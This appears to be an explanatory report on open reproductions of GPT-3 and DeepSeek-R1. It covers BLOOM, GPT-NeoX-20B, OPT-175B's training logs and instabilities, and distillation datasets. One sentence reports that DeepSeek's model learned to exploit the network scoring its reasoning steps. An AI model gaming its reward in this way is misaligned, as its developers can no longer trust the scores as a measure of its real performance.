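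The GPT-NeoX-20B paper gives some support to both sides. Black and colleagues mention that they lacked the resources for large experiments and could not afford to test OpenAI's models with five examples per question. They also discuss the danger of speeding up AI development at some length, but do not give it as a reason for stopping at 20 billion parameters. They consider the release acceptable partly because the most aggressive developers already had stronger models, and they warn that this argument depends on the circumstances.

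EleutherAI fell short of its original goal, so Cottier's classification is fair. But there is no sign that EleutherAI trained a model of GPT-3's size and got poor results, so its decision to stop is weak evidence that the GPT-3 paper omitted something essential. The scores of its 20-billion-parameter model suggest that the paper omitted nothing essential for training a model of that size.

### BLOOM's organisation and data

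BigScience began with a grant of computer time from GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer. The company Hugging Face and French language researchers started the project. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that people from 38 countries took part in 30 working groups, and that hundreds contributed directly to what the project released. The training run used 384 A100 GPUs for about three and a half months, a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours.

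The participants wanted a model that more of the world could use, so they trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They started with eight widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help choose sources. Any group of at least three fluent speakers could add another language if it took responsibility for choosing its texts. Their dataset, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes from 498 sources. About 30% of it is English, 16% simplified Chinese and 13% French, while some African languages have less than a megabyte.

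If tokens are divided among the languages roughly as bytes are, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion English tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them English. Training on many languages therefore made it harder for BLOOM to match GPT-3 on English tests.

BigScience was more open about its data than OpenAI was, but because of licences, privacy and agreements with the owners, it could distribute only 223 of the 498 parts. It invited researchers to apply for access to the rest. Outsiders rebuilding BLOOM would have a much better description of the data than GPT-3's rebuilders had, but they might still have to replace some of the data.

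### Choosing a design with small experiments

Le Scao and colleagues considered copying an existing model exactly but decided to start from a familiar design and test changes to it, keeping to model types that public software already supported. In most of these tests, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens and compared their average accuracy on the 27 English tasks. Data or training length differs between the rows below, so scores are comparable only within a row.

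| Choice | Average accuracy, in per cent | BLOOM's design |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding word order | none 41.2; learned, as in GPT-3, 41.7; rotary, as in GPT-NeoX-20B, 41.5; ALiBi 43.7 | ALiBi |
| Activation function (the formula applied inside each layer) | GELU 42.8; SwiGLU 43.0 | GELU |
| Extra normalisation after the input layer | without 43.5; with 42.2 | with |
| Training languages | English only 41.7; 13 languages 38.6 | 46 languages |

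ALiBi weakens the attention between two tokens as the distance between them grows. It beat GPT-3's method by two points, so copying the published design exactly would probably have produced a slightly worse model. The team rejected SwiGLU after measuring slower training with it. They later traced the slowdown to a layer size that was poorly suited to the GPUs, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

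The extra normalisation lowered accuracy in small experiments, but these could not show whether the large model needed it. BigScience kept it because it had made training more stable in trial runs with 104 billion parameters. Those trials used a number format that can't represent very large values. The final run used a format with a wider range, which Le Scao and colleagues think may have made the extra normalisation unnecessary.

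Switching to 13 languages lowered the model's score by 3.2 points, more than a third of its lead over guessing. The loss may have been smaller in the final model, because the team found that larger models handled many languages more easily. The team also cites later research in which models behaved differently above 6.7 billion parameters, so conclusions from a 1.3-billion-parameter test are less certain.

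BLOOM is almost exactly the size of GPT-3, but BigScience arrived at 176 billion parameters from its own budget:

1. The grant provided 18 weeks on 384 GPUs, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours.
2. The team expected each GPU to perform 100 trillion useful operations a second. After a margin for interruptions, this gave 4,500 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 had used about 3,650.
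3. Their formula for the best use of that budget suggested 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens.
4. They wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that the rarer languages would get enough training. This limited the model to about 160 to 200 billion parameters.
5. Earlier research recommended 70 to 80 layers for a model of that size. They measured the speed of 20 designs and chose one with 70 layers.

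While BLOOM was in training, DeepMind published research indicating that compute budgets like BigScience's were better used to train smaller models on more text. For BigScience, this implied a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The team did not have that much good multilingual text, so it responded to the research by repeating 25 billion tokens at the end of the run.

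### How BLOOM compares with GPT-3

In English tests cited by Le Scao and colleagues, BLOOM was about as accurate as the first version of GPT-3 Davinci and less accurate than Meta's OPT-175B. The results come from HELM, a broad set of tests in which models see five examples before each question.

On seven tests from SuperGLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, BLOOM generally scored lower than OPT-175B without examples in the prompt. With one example, it scored higher on four tests and was level on the rest. That advantage may not mean much, because the models' average results on most of these tests were close to guessing. On a programming test, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, solved 15.4%. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, BLOOM solved 55% and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 41%.

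| | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 20 billion | 176 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 44 | 70 |
| Width | 12,288 | 6,144 | 14,336 |
| Encoding of word order | learned | rotary | ALiBi |
| Learning rate | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tokens per update | 3.2 million | 3.15 million | 4.2 million |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 472 billion | 366 billion |
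| Compute, by the six-operations estimate | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

BLOOM is comparable to GPT-3 but is not a replica, because its architecture, tokenizer and languages all differ. Its English scores show that a publicly funded collaboration could build a model of about GPT-3's ability within roughly two and a half years. The scores are weak evidence about GPT-3's published design, because BigScience changed parts of it.

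Both projects relied on the GPT-3 paper for settings that would have taken too much compute to test at full size. BLOOM has the same learning rate as GPT-3, and EleutherAI worked out its own from two of OpenAI's. In their 104-billion-parameter trials, Le Scao and colleagues tried other values for several settings to make training more stable, but found no benefit. The table of settings was probably among the most useful parts of the paper for these groups, because each entry saved them a series of large training runs.

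### What the projects needed besides the paper

Neither group paid market prices for its main training run. CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI's GPUs, and French public bodies supplied BigScience's. BigScience's compute allocation was more than six times what EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. That difference alone explains much of why BigScience reached GPT-3's size and EleutherAI did not.

Both projects divided their models among chips using software built on Megatron-LM, published by NVIDIA, and DeepSpeed, published by Microsoft. Together, these share the work in three ways. In GPT-NeoX-20B's set-up, two GPUs shared the calculations within each layer, and four such pairs each held a quarter of the layers, so eight GPUs held one complete copy of the model. The 96 GPUs held 12 copies, which processed different text and combined their updates after each batch. DeepSpeed also spread the training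 algorithm's records across the copies to save memory.

Brown and colleagues had mentioned the first two methods in a sentence. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed provided working code for them, and BigScience's fastest configuration reached half of the A100's theoretical top speed. BigScience did not consider mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, because no widely used GPU software existed for training them at that scale.

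BigScience had help from people who had written these tools. Its engineering credits include Mohammad Shoeybi, first author of the Megatron-LM paper, and Jeff Rasley, first author of the DeepSpeed paper, along with several of their co-authors. The credits do not specify what each person did, so it is hard to tell how much time their help saved. EleutherAI lists none of these engineers as authors of its paper, and thanks CoreWeave's staff for the computing infrastructure.

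BigScience also built on EleutherAI's work. It used EleutherAI's testing software to compare designs and trained some of its experimental models on the Pile. Stella Biderman and Jason Phang, who helped write the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, also worked on BLOOM's design study.

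## The public training logs of OPT-175B and BLOOM

A paper on a language model usually gives the final training settings and leaves out the failed runs. Two teams that built models of GPT-3's size also published their working notes. Meta released a 114-page logbook with OPT-175B in May 2022, and BigScience kept public notes, called chronicles, on BLOOM and the trial runs before it.

### Meta's plan

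*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, built to roughly match the GPT-3 models in size and performance. OPT-175B has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-3. Meta let anyone download the smaller models and gave researchers the largest one on request.

The OPT-175B team trained the model on news, stories, books, parts of the Pile and a large archive of Reddit discussions. Removing duplicates left about 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion meant using much of the text more than once. The team left out other parts of the Pile because they made training less stable in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

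Meta AI trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs. Each performed up to 147 trillion useful operations a second, a little under half of the chip's theoretical top speed. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that this was about 17% faster than the speed NVIDIA's researchers had published for similar hardware.

Meta also claimed that developing OPT-175B had caused only one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions. It compared 75 tons for OPT-175B with an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. Part of the saving came from newer chips. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues add that their total roughly doubles with smaller models, experiments and downtime included. The claim therefore describes the final training run better than the whole project.

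Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described the project in a talk in December 2022. According to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on the event, Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months to design and tune the model.

### False starts and broken machines

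The engineers spent the first month on about ten runs that they abandoned. They began with settings from another project in their lab, then moved towards those in the GPT-3 paper. They also tried different limits on the gradient, the raw adjustment that training calculates from each batch, and often undid a change soon after making it. Some of the trouble came from a bug in the code that split calculations among the GPUs, so the runs before they found it may be poor evidence of whether the settings were good.

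Run 11 was the first attempt at a complete training run, based on the team's best guesses. The main training period lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so the abandoned runs probably took place in October. During run 11, the engineers tightened the limit on the gradient, replaced the formula applied inside each layer (GELU) with a simpler one (ReLU), and switched to a learned encoding of word order. The new encoding brought the model closer to GPT-3's design, but ReLU took it further away. The instability returned in run 12. The team also trained a version with 66 billion parameters, which was even less stable than the large one and needed several restarts, so size alone can't explain the instability.

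Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over the two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in all. If each machine held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used 124 machines at a time, so the team replaced nearly as many as it started with. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts, based on subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of machines replaced. This estimate is too high if one restart sometimes removed several machines.

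People also made mistakes. According to a logbook entry quoted in an online discussion, the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to add spare machines.

The run needed about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, a figure that seems to include calculations repeated to save memory. If each of the 992 GPUs had performed 147 trillion operations a second, the run would have finished in 34 days. It took 63 calendar days, or 56 by Zhang's count, and an outside analyst estimated the uptime at 51.7% to 58.9%. The true uptime may have been higher, because 147 trillion was the highest speed the team reported and the average may have been lower.

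By this estimate, Meta spent a month on false starts and then lost three to four weeks of the main run to failures and instability, about two months in total. OPT-175B was released two years after the GPT-3 paper, so most of the delay must fall outside the period that the logbook covers.

A less experienced team would probably have lost more than Meta recorded in its logbook. Meta's researchers had already trained an ordinary language model with 13 billion parameters and a much larger one that used only part of its network for each token. They also had enough GPUs to abandon ten runs and still finish within three months.

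### A loss divergence, step by step

Most of the calculations in OPT-175B's training used FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, so 256 × 256 is out of range. Very small numbers round to zero, which is a problem because many gradients are very small.

To keep small gradients from rounding to zero, the training program multiplies the model's error by a scaling factor before it calculates the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If a result is too large for the number format, the program skips that update and lowers the factor. After a period without overflow, it raises the factor again. Zhang and colleagues call this factor the loss scalar. If it keeps falling, the gradients are still overflowing despite the lower factor.

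A typical loss divergence in OPT-175B's training went like this:

1. The loss scalar fell towards zero, and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply. The model's error started to rise, often after the scalar had begun to fall.
2. The engineers looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the scalar was still at least 1. They also wanted the last layer's outputs to have been shrinking after that point.
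3. They lowered the learning rate and restarted from that checkpoint.
4. If the model's error fell again, they let the run continue. The changes in learning rate also had a clear effect on its error on unseen text.

The team also tried other remedies. Early in training, it cut the limit on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. Resetting the loss scalar by hand let the run recover from some divergences but not others. The team replaced its training algorithm, AdamW, with a simpler one, but the model soon stopped improving and the team switched back. Switching to a newer version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, slowed the growth of the last layer's outputs and made training faster.

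Some of OPT-175B's divergences may have occurred because Meta did not use the learning rate that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Meta's paper gives a peak rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's, although the OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters used the same rates as the GPT-3 models of their size. OPT-175B also processed about 2 million tokens per update, compared with GPT-3's 3.2 million. A higher rate makes each update larger and a smaller batch makes it noisier, and both tend to make training less stable.

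The choice of FP16 is another possible cause. A100 GPUs also support BF16, a 16-bit format that can hold far larger numbers but with less precision. Teague calls Meta's failure to use it an oversight. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs, which do not support BF16, so its engineers may have faced the same problem with FP16. Their paper does not describe the problem or explain how they avoided it.

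### BigScience's failed trial

BigScience had similar problems at about the same time, in a trial run of a 104-billion-parameter model. The upload history of its *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) shows that the trial was under way by 24 September 2021 and that BigScience was still uploading data on 30 November.

The engineers never meant to finish the 104B model, so Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* is too harsh in calling the trial a "complete failure" after several months of work. According to the project page, *tr8-104B-wide*, they expected models above 100 billion parameters to become unstable and wanted to meet the problem early. They deliberately chose an unusual shape, with a width of 16,384 and only 32 layers. The ratio of width to layers was 512, compared with the usual 150 to 200 and GPT-3's 128. This may have made the trial less stable than a model of the same size with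 an ordinary shape.

The model's error jumped repeatedly and usually did not come back down. Sometimes it recovered after about 2,000 updates, and sometimes it drifted upwards without a jump. The engineers tried returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the text the model had been processing when the error jumped. They also tried changing the random seed, but the problem usually appeared somewhere else. Halving the learning rate helped until update 11,500, when the error jumped and again took about 2,000 updates to recover.

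One cause was the size of the random starting weights. Megatron-LM drew them from a normal distribution with a default standard deviation of 0.02. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recall that the trial could not get past its first few thousand updates until the team noticed that this default was much too large.

This default causes trouble in a wide network because each value in a layer is a sum over all the values in the layer before it. If those values have a typical size of 1, a sum over n of them has a typical size of about √n times the weights' standard deviation. For GPT-2, which was 1,600 wide, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives 0.8. For the trial model it gives 2.56, so each such step would more than double the signal. BigScience therefore used smaller starting weights in later versions of the trial, and for BLOOM it adopted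 a formula from a paper on a 530-billion-parameter model by Microsoft and NVIDIA:

standard deviation = √(1 ÷ (3 × width))

For BLOOM's width of 14,336, this gives 0.0048. The typical size of the sum is then about 0.58, whatever the width.

The GPT-3 paper refers to GPT-2 for its weight initialization and gives no value. Meta's team handled this omission more easily because it copied 0.006 from Megatron-LM's example script for a GPT-3-sized model. The formula gives 0.0052 for that width. Other developers' code thus supplied the missing value, but only to people who checked the example script instead of relying on the default.

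### BLOOM's final run

BigScience made several changes before it started to train BLOOM in March 2022:

| | OPT-175B | 104-billion-parameter trial | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 | FP16 | BF16 |
| Standard deviation of starting weights | 0.006 | 0.02, later 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| Extra normalisation after the input layer | none reported | added during the trial | yes |
| Width ÷ layers | 128 | 512 at first | 205 |
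| Highest learning rate | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵, halved in one experiment | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Result | finished after many divergences | abandoned | finished with few problems |

The switch to BF16 required a new version of the training algorithm, which Olatunji Ruwase, a developer of Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, wrote in January 2022. BF16 is so imprecise that adding many small numbers can lose some of them, so his version keeps those running totals in a 32-bit format.

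Hugging Face describes the two months before the run as the hardest part of the project. The team got its A100s at the last moment and was still fixing bugs in the new code. Other problems appeared only when the team used all 48 machines. For example, the program froze until the engineers changed a debugging setting and split the optimizer's data into smaller groups. A researcher with the published design and a few GPUs would not have seen these problems.

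BLOOM's training went smoothly once it began. One or two GPUs failed each week, and because the team saved a checkpoint every three hours, each failure lost them about an hour and a half of training on average. Several other problems, including a software bug and full disks, stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours each. Assuming five such stoppages, BLOOM lost perhaps 2 to 4% of its three and a half months of training, while OPT-175B lost more than 40% of its main run.

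Some of that difference comes from the machines. OPT-175B had about 12 restarts a week on 992 GPUs, or 1.2 a week per 100 GPUs, if the team's estimate of automatic restarts is right. BLOOM's rate was between 0.25 and 0.5. Meta's later model Llama 3 had 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or 0.34 a week per 100, which suggests that OPT-175B's cluster was unusually unreliable. Llama 3's engineers had also automated nearly all the recoveries, while OPT-175B's team handled about a third of its restarts by hand.

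### Why the logs don't identify the fix that worked

BigScience's engineers do not fully agree on why BLOOM was so much more stable than the trial. Hugging Face gives most of the credit to BF16, which the Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed developers had recommended after training a 530-billion-parameter model. Bekman and Foreman think the smaller starting weights were also crucial. Both explanations are plausible, but the team changed the number format, the starting weights and the shape of the network before the same run. Separating their effects would have taken several more runs of the same size.

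This uncertainty can have a lasting effect on a model's design. BigScience kept the trial's extra normalisation in BLOOM, though this may have reduced its accuracy. A log shows why the team was worried enough to keep it, but not whether BLOOM would have been unstable without it.

There are competing explanations for why even the most common remedy, going back to a checkpoint, works. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting and concluded that this helped. Google's engineers saw similar jumps while training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped a few batches of text, because the jumps seemed to depend on particular batches. Both methods got training going again, but this doesn't establish that the developers had found the cause, since a restart also changes the conditions under which the model trains on the next batch.

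Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers usually omit changes made during a run because developers lack the resources to test each one properly. This explanation is more innocent than secrecy, and it fits how Meta's team worked. According to Zhang's talk, the engineers had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by arguing among themselves. Even with a complete logbook of those decisions, someone training on different data or machines will still have to judge which to copy.

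The logs are more reliable as a record of which problems came up than as an explanation of why a fix worked. Two separate teams found FP16 hard to work with in models of this size, and BigScience published its experience early enough for others to plan around it. Someone starting a similar run could avoid some of the problems that delayed these teams by weeks by choosing BF16, using small starting weights and setting aside spare machines before training began.

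### How close OPT-175B came to GPT-3

OPT-175B came close to GPT-3 on the 16 standard language tests that Zhang and colleagues used. They tried to copy OpenAI's prompts and scoring. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tests. It did worse on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on MultiRC, a reading test. On three other tests the results varied erratically with model size, probably because the tests were small (one had only 56 questions).

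The OPT team's averages exclude MultiRC, where GPT-3 scored higher, and WiC, a word-meaning test where OPT scored higher. Excluding one test from each side is reasonable, but it also removes two of the largest differences between the models. When the team ran OpenAI's model on MultiRC through the API, it could not reproduce the score in the GPT-3 paper, so at least some of the gap on that test comes from the scoring method.

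The comparison is less clear when the models see worked examples first. Meta's paper describes OPT and GPT-3 as similar on average in its text, but says in the caption to the corresponding chart that OPT lags behind. This matters because GPT-3 was famous for learning from a few examples. The HELM results, which also used worked examples, give OPT-175B some independent support because it did better than BLOOM, which was about level with GPT-3 Davinci.

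Meta also compared OPT-175B with Davinci on tests of social bias and offensive language:

| Test | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hate speech, no examples (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Recognising hate speech, yes-or-no answers after several examples (higher is better) | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotypes (lower is better) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, stereotypes and language ability combined (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 |

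OPT-175B was also more likely than Davinci to continue a text with toxic language. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Reddit discussions in its training data made it both better at recognising abuse and more likely to produce it. They also note that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the API version of Davinci, which could explain part of the difference. If the training data did contribute, the incomplete description of GPT-3's training text affected the rebuild's behaviour even where it had little effect on average test scores.

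People who used OPT-175B often found it less impressive than its test scores suggested. After Cottier published his case studies, readers told him that practitioners considered the model much worse than GPT-3, and some thought it worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier had counted it as a successful replication under his 2% test, but he replied that he probably wouldn't if he were starting again. He had waited several months to publish the report and had missed some of the evidence that appeared in the meantime.

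The complaints are informal, and some may be unfair, because by late 2022 OpenAI's customers were using newer versions of GPT-3 that had received further training. Cottier doubted that this mattered much, because Meta had compared its test scores with those in the original GPT-3 paper. That supports the benchmark comparison but doesn't show which version the disappointed users had in mind. The complaint about GPT-NeoX-20B is harder to dismiss, since EleutherAI had not improved that model in the meantime.

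The good scores are compatible with the complaints, because in most of the 16 tests a model chooses between given answers, which hardly measures how well it writes. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that OPT-175B repeated itself, easily got stuck in loops and handled direct instructions badly. GPT-3's original version had similar weaknesses, and no controlled comparison of the two models' writing shows how much worse OPT-175B was. OPT-175B came close to GPT-3 on the published tests, but that is weaker evidence of a faithful rebuild than Cottier first thought.

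### Logs from later projects

Other teams later published logs too. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public logs of large training runs as of February 2024. Besides those for OPT-175B, BLOOM and BigScience's trial, it includes logs for Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, Hugging Face's image-and-text model IDEFICS-80B, and a finance model from Bloomberg. The newest are from 2023, but the list relies partly on reader submissions, so it may be missing some.

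The clearest later example is Marin, an open project that began releasing language models in 2025. Its reports cover failed attempts as well as final settings. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link experiments to the public discussions about them and to automatic records of the runs. According to Marin's published retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, the batch size grew from about 4 million tokens to 12 million and then 16 million during training.

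Like Meta's OPT-175B, Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had repeated jumps in its error during training. Marin tried a tighter limit on the gradient, skipping unusual updates and capping the size of updates, but none of these made much difference. The team had some hope for capping because unusually large updates always came just before a jump. Then the error jumped and did not return to its earlier level. Marin was already using BF16 for most calculations in its 8-billion-parameter model, so newer projects' difficulties may have causes other than the narrow range of FP16.

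Automatic records can be much more detailed than a logbook. The *rig training logs* cover 342 runs of small language models, with the error and learning rate at every update and separate measurements for each layer. Many of the runs form series that vary the batch size or learning rate, so readers can isolate the effect of a setting, which they could not do with Meta's logbook. But several of these series use models with only 60 to 500 million parameters, and Zhang said many of OPT-175B's problems were hard to reproduce at smaller sizes.

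## The first open copies of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, so outside developers could run the model on their own machines, compare their models with it and use it to generate training data. Most of the first copies were trained on data generated by R1, which made them quick to build but poor tests of what outsiders could have done with DeepSeek's report alone.

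### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

Along with R1 and the report, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It had built R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it published in December 2024, so a group with enough chips could start from the same model.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between set markers. The training algorithm, called GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same question.

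R1's training had four stages:

1. The engineers trained the base model on several thousand long worked solutions, so that it would write readable reasoning from the start.
2. They applied the same reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance.
3. They had the resulting model solve many problems and kept about 600,000 correct, readable solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then trained the base model again on the whole collection.
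4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning. It combined the automatic checks with reward models, which are networks that score how helpful or harmless a response is.

The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two results:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition), % | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad), % | 88.1 | 78.8 |
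| LiveCodeBench (programming), % | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, share of comparisons won), % | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1's extra training stages did little for competition mathematics, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The stages helped a great deal with programming and general requests. A group that mainly wanted R1's mathematical ability could therefore try to reproduce R1-Zero, which needed only questions with checkable answers. Reproducing all of R1 also required worked solutions, general examples and reward models, none of which DeepSeek released.

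DeepSeek did not release the training code or data, and at first it also withheld most of the training settings, including the learning rate. The score that the copies were trying to match later changed too. The January report gave R1-Zero 71.0% on AIME 2024, and the later, expanded version gave it about seven points more.

The report described two failures. DeepSeek had tried to reward individual steps of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored the steps. DeepSeek had also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, but text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and it was hard to train a network to score half-finished answers. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still make these methods work, but its failures gave rebuilders a reason to try the simpler method first.

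### TinyZero

On 24 January, four days after the release, a group led by Jiayi Pan at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. The group had used R1-Zero's approach to train a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, for example, a correct answer is 4 × 25 − 6. A short program can check any answer. The training cost less than $30.

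*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of replication projects, lists TinyZero's starting point as Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. TinyZero's developers rewarded accuracy and format, as DeepSeek did, but used PPO, an older algorithm than DeepSeek's GRPO.

During training, the model started to check its own attempts and try other combinations when one failed. TinyZero thus reproduced, on one narrow task, DeepSeek's observation that a model can learn to check itself from rewards alone. Some press reports wrongly said that the group had recreated DeepSeek-R1 for $30. Playing Countdown well does not show that a model can solve competition problems, write programs or answer ordinary questions.

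The two projects also differed in scale. At the $2 an hour at which DeepSeek later priced its chips, TinyZero's $30 would pay for 15 hours on one chip, while R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours. TinyZero's task was also much easier. DeepSeek's training questions included the 24 game, which is similar to Countdown, but only as one kind of puzzle among 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek's early trials on AIME had failed with models more than twice the size of TinyZero's, so success at Countdown was weak evidence that the method would work on hard mathematics at that size.

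### Open-R1

Hugging Face, the company that had helped start BLOOM, set out to rebuild the whole training process in public. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) divides the work into three steps:

1. Match DeepSeek's distilled models by training on solutions written by R1.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require large new sets of questions.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

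The first parts of the code were ready on 2 February. On 10 February Hugging Face released 220,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics problems, and in March it added 100,000 solutions to about 10,000 programming problems. It declared step 1 complete on 26 May, 18 weeks after R1's release. By then it had assembled 350,000 checked reasoning traces (R1's written-out working) in mathematics, programming and science. It had also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

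| Test, in per cent | DeepSeek's 7B, DeepSeek's figures | DeepSeek's 7B, Hugging Face's figures | Hugging Face's 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 49.1 | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.6 | 37.4 | 39.4 |

Hugging Face's model averages 58.5% over the four tests, compared with 58.7% for DeepSeek's model in Hugging Face's measurements. Its small lead on AIME means little, because the test has only 30 problems and Hugging Face elsewhere measured DeepSeek's model at 50.8%. The gap on MATH-500 is more likely to reflect a real difference. Hugging Face's model got about 22 more of the 500 problems wrong, a larger gap than that between the published measurements of DeepSeek's model, which range from 92.8% to 94.5%. Step 1 therefore produced a close match overall, with a weakness in ordinary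 mathematics problems.

Hugging Face could not fully reproduce DeepSeek's scores even when it tested DeepSeek's own weights. These models answer differently each time, so testers average several attempts at each question. The January report gave only a range of 4 to 64 attempts, depending on the test. Hugging Face chose 64 for AIME and measured the 70-billion-parameter distilled model at 63.0%, compared with DeepSeek's 70.0%. It thought the number of attempts probably explained such differences. But the expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* later stated that DeepSeek had also used 64 attempts on AIME. With that many, chance should move a score by only about one point, so most of the seven-point gap must come from something else, perhaps the software or the wording of the prompt.

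Hugging Face does not appear to have finished steps 2 and 3. The project page has no news after 26 May 2025, and in May 2026 it still described Open-R1 as a work in progress. The company did publish code for reinforcement learning with GRPO, with example settings for small models, so it had started on the tools for step 2. Other groups took the reinforcement learning further in projects such as Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO.

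### Distilled datasets from 817 to 1.4 million examples

Many other groups also trained models on R1's solutions. They typically collected questions with known answers, had R1 solve them, threw out the wrong solutions and trained a smaller model on the rest. Zhang and colleagues gathered the projects' reported scores. All the models below come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Dataset | Examples | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 | 7B model, AIME 2024 |
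|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 44.5 | – |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 | – | 20.0 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0 | 64.3 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 49.3 | 31.3 |
| Open-R1, February version | 220,000 | – | – | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | – | 55.5 |
| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | – | – | 30.0 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – | – |

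Among the 32-billion-parameter models, more data improved scores only up to a point. Light-R1 reached DeepSeek's score with a tenth of the examples, and AM scored no higher than DeepSeek with nearly twice as many. LIMO used about a thousandth as many examples as DeepSeek and scored 57.1%. That is within 16 points of DeepSeek's score and higher than the 47.0% DeepSeek achieved with reinforcement learning on a model of the same size.

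The small datasets took more work than their size suggests. LIMO started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that an existing model could solve within a few attempts, and picked the best solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. s1 cut 59,000 questions to 1,000. Light-R1 had a small model attempt a million problems and kept those the model usually failed. A few hundred examples can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so the examples probably worked mainly by getting the model to reason at length with mathematics it had already learned.

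The starting models also differed. DeepSeek and AM began with base models, while the other projects in the table used versions that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues consider those versions stronger, which would give the small datasets an advantage. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek may have had a better starting model than Synthetic-1. DeepSeek used a model specialised in mathematics and scored 55.5%, while Synthetic-1's developers used a general model and scored 30.0% with more examples. Hugging Face's score rose from 36.7% in February to 52.7% in May, but it had changed the starting model, the data and probably some settings, so the rise can't be attributed to the data alone.

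Many of these scores are also imprecise. Several match a whole number of correct answers out of 30 (56.7% is 17 out of 30), which suggests that the testers ran each question only once. If so, one more correct answer would add 3.3 points.

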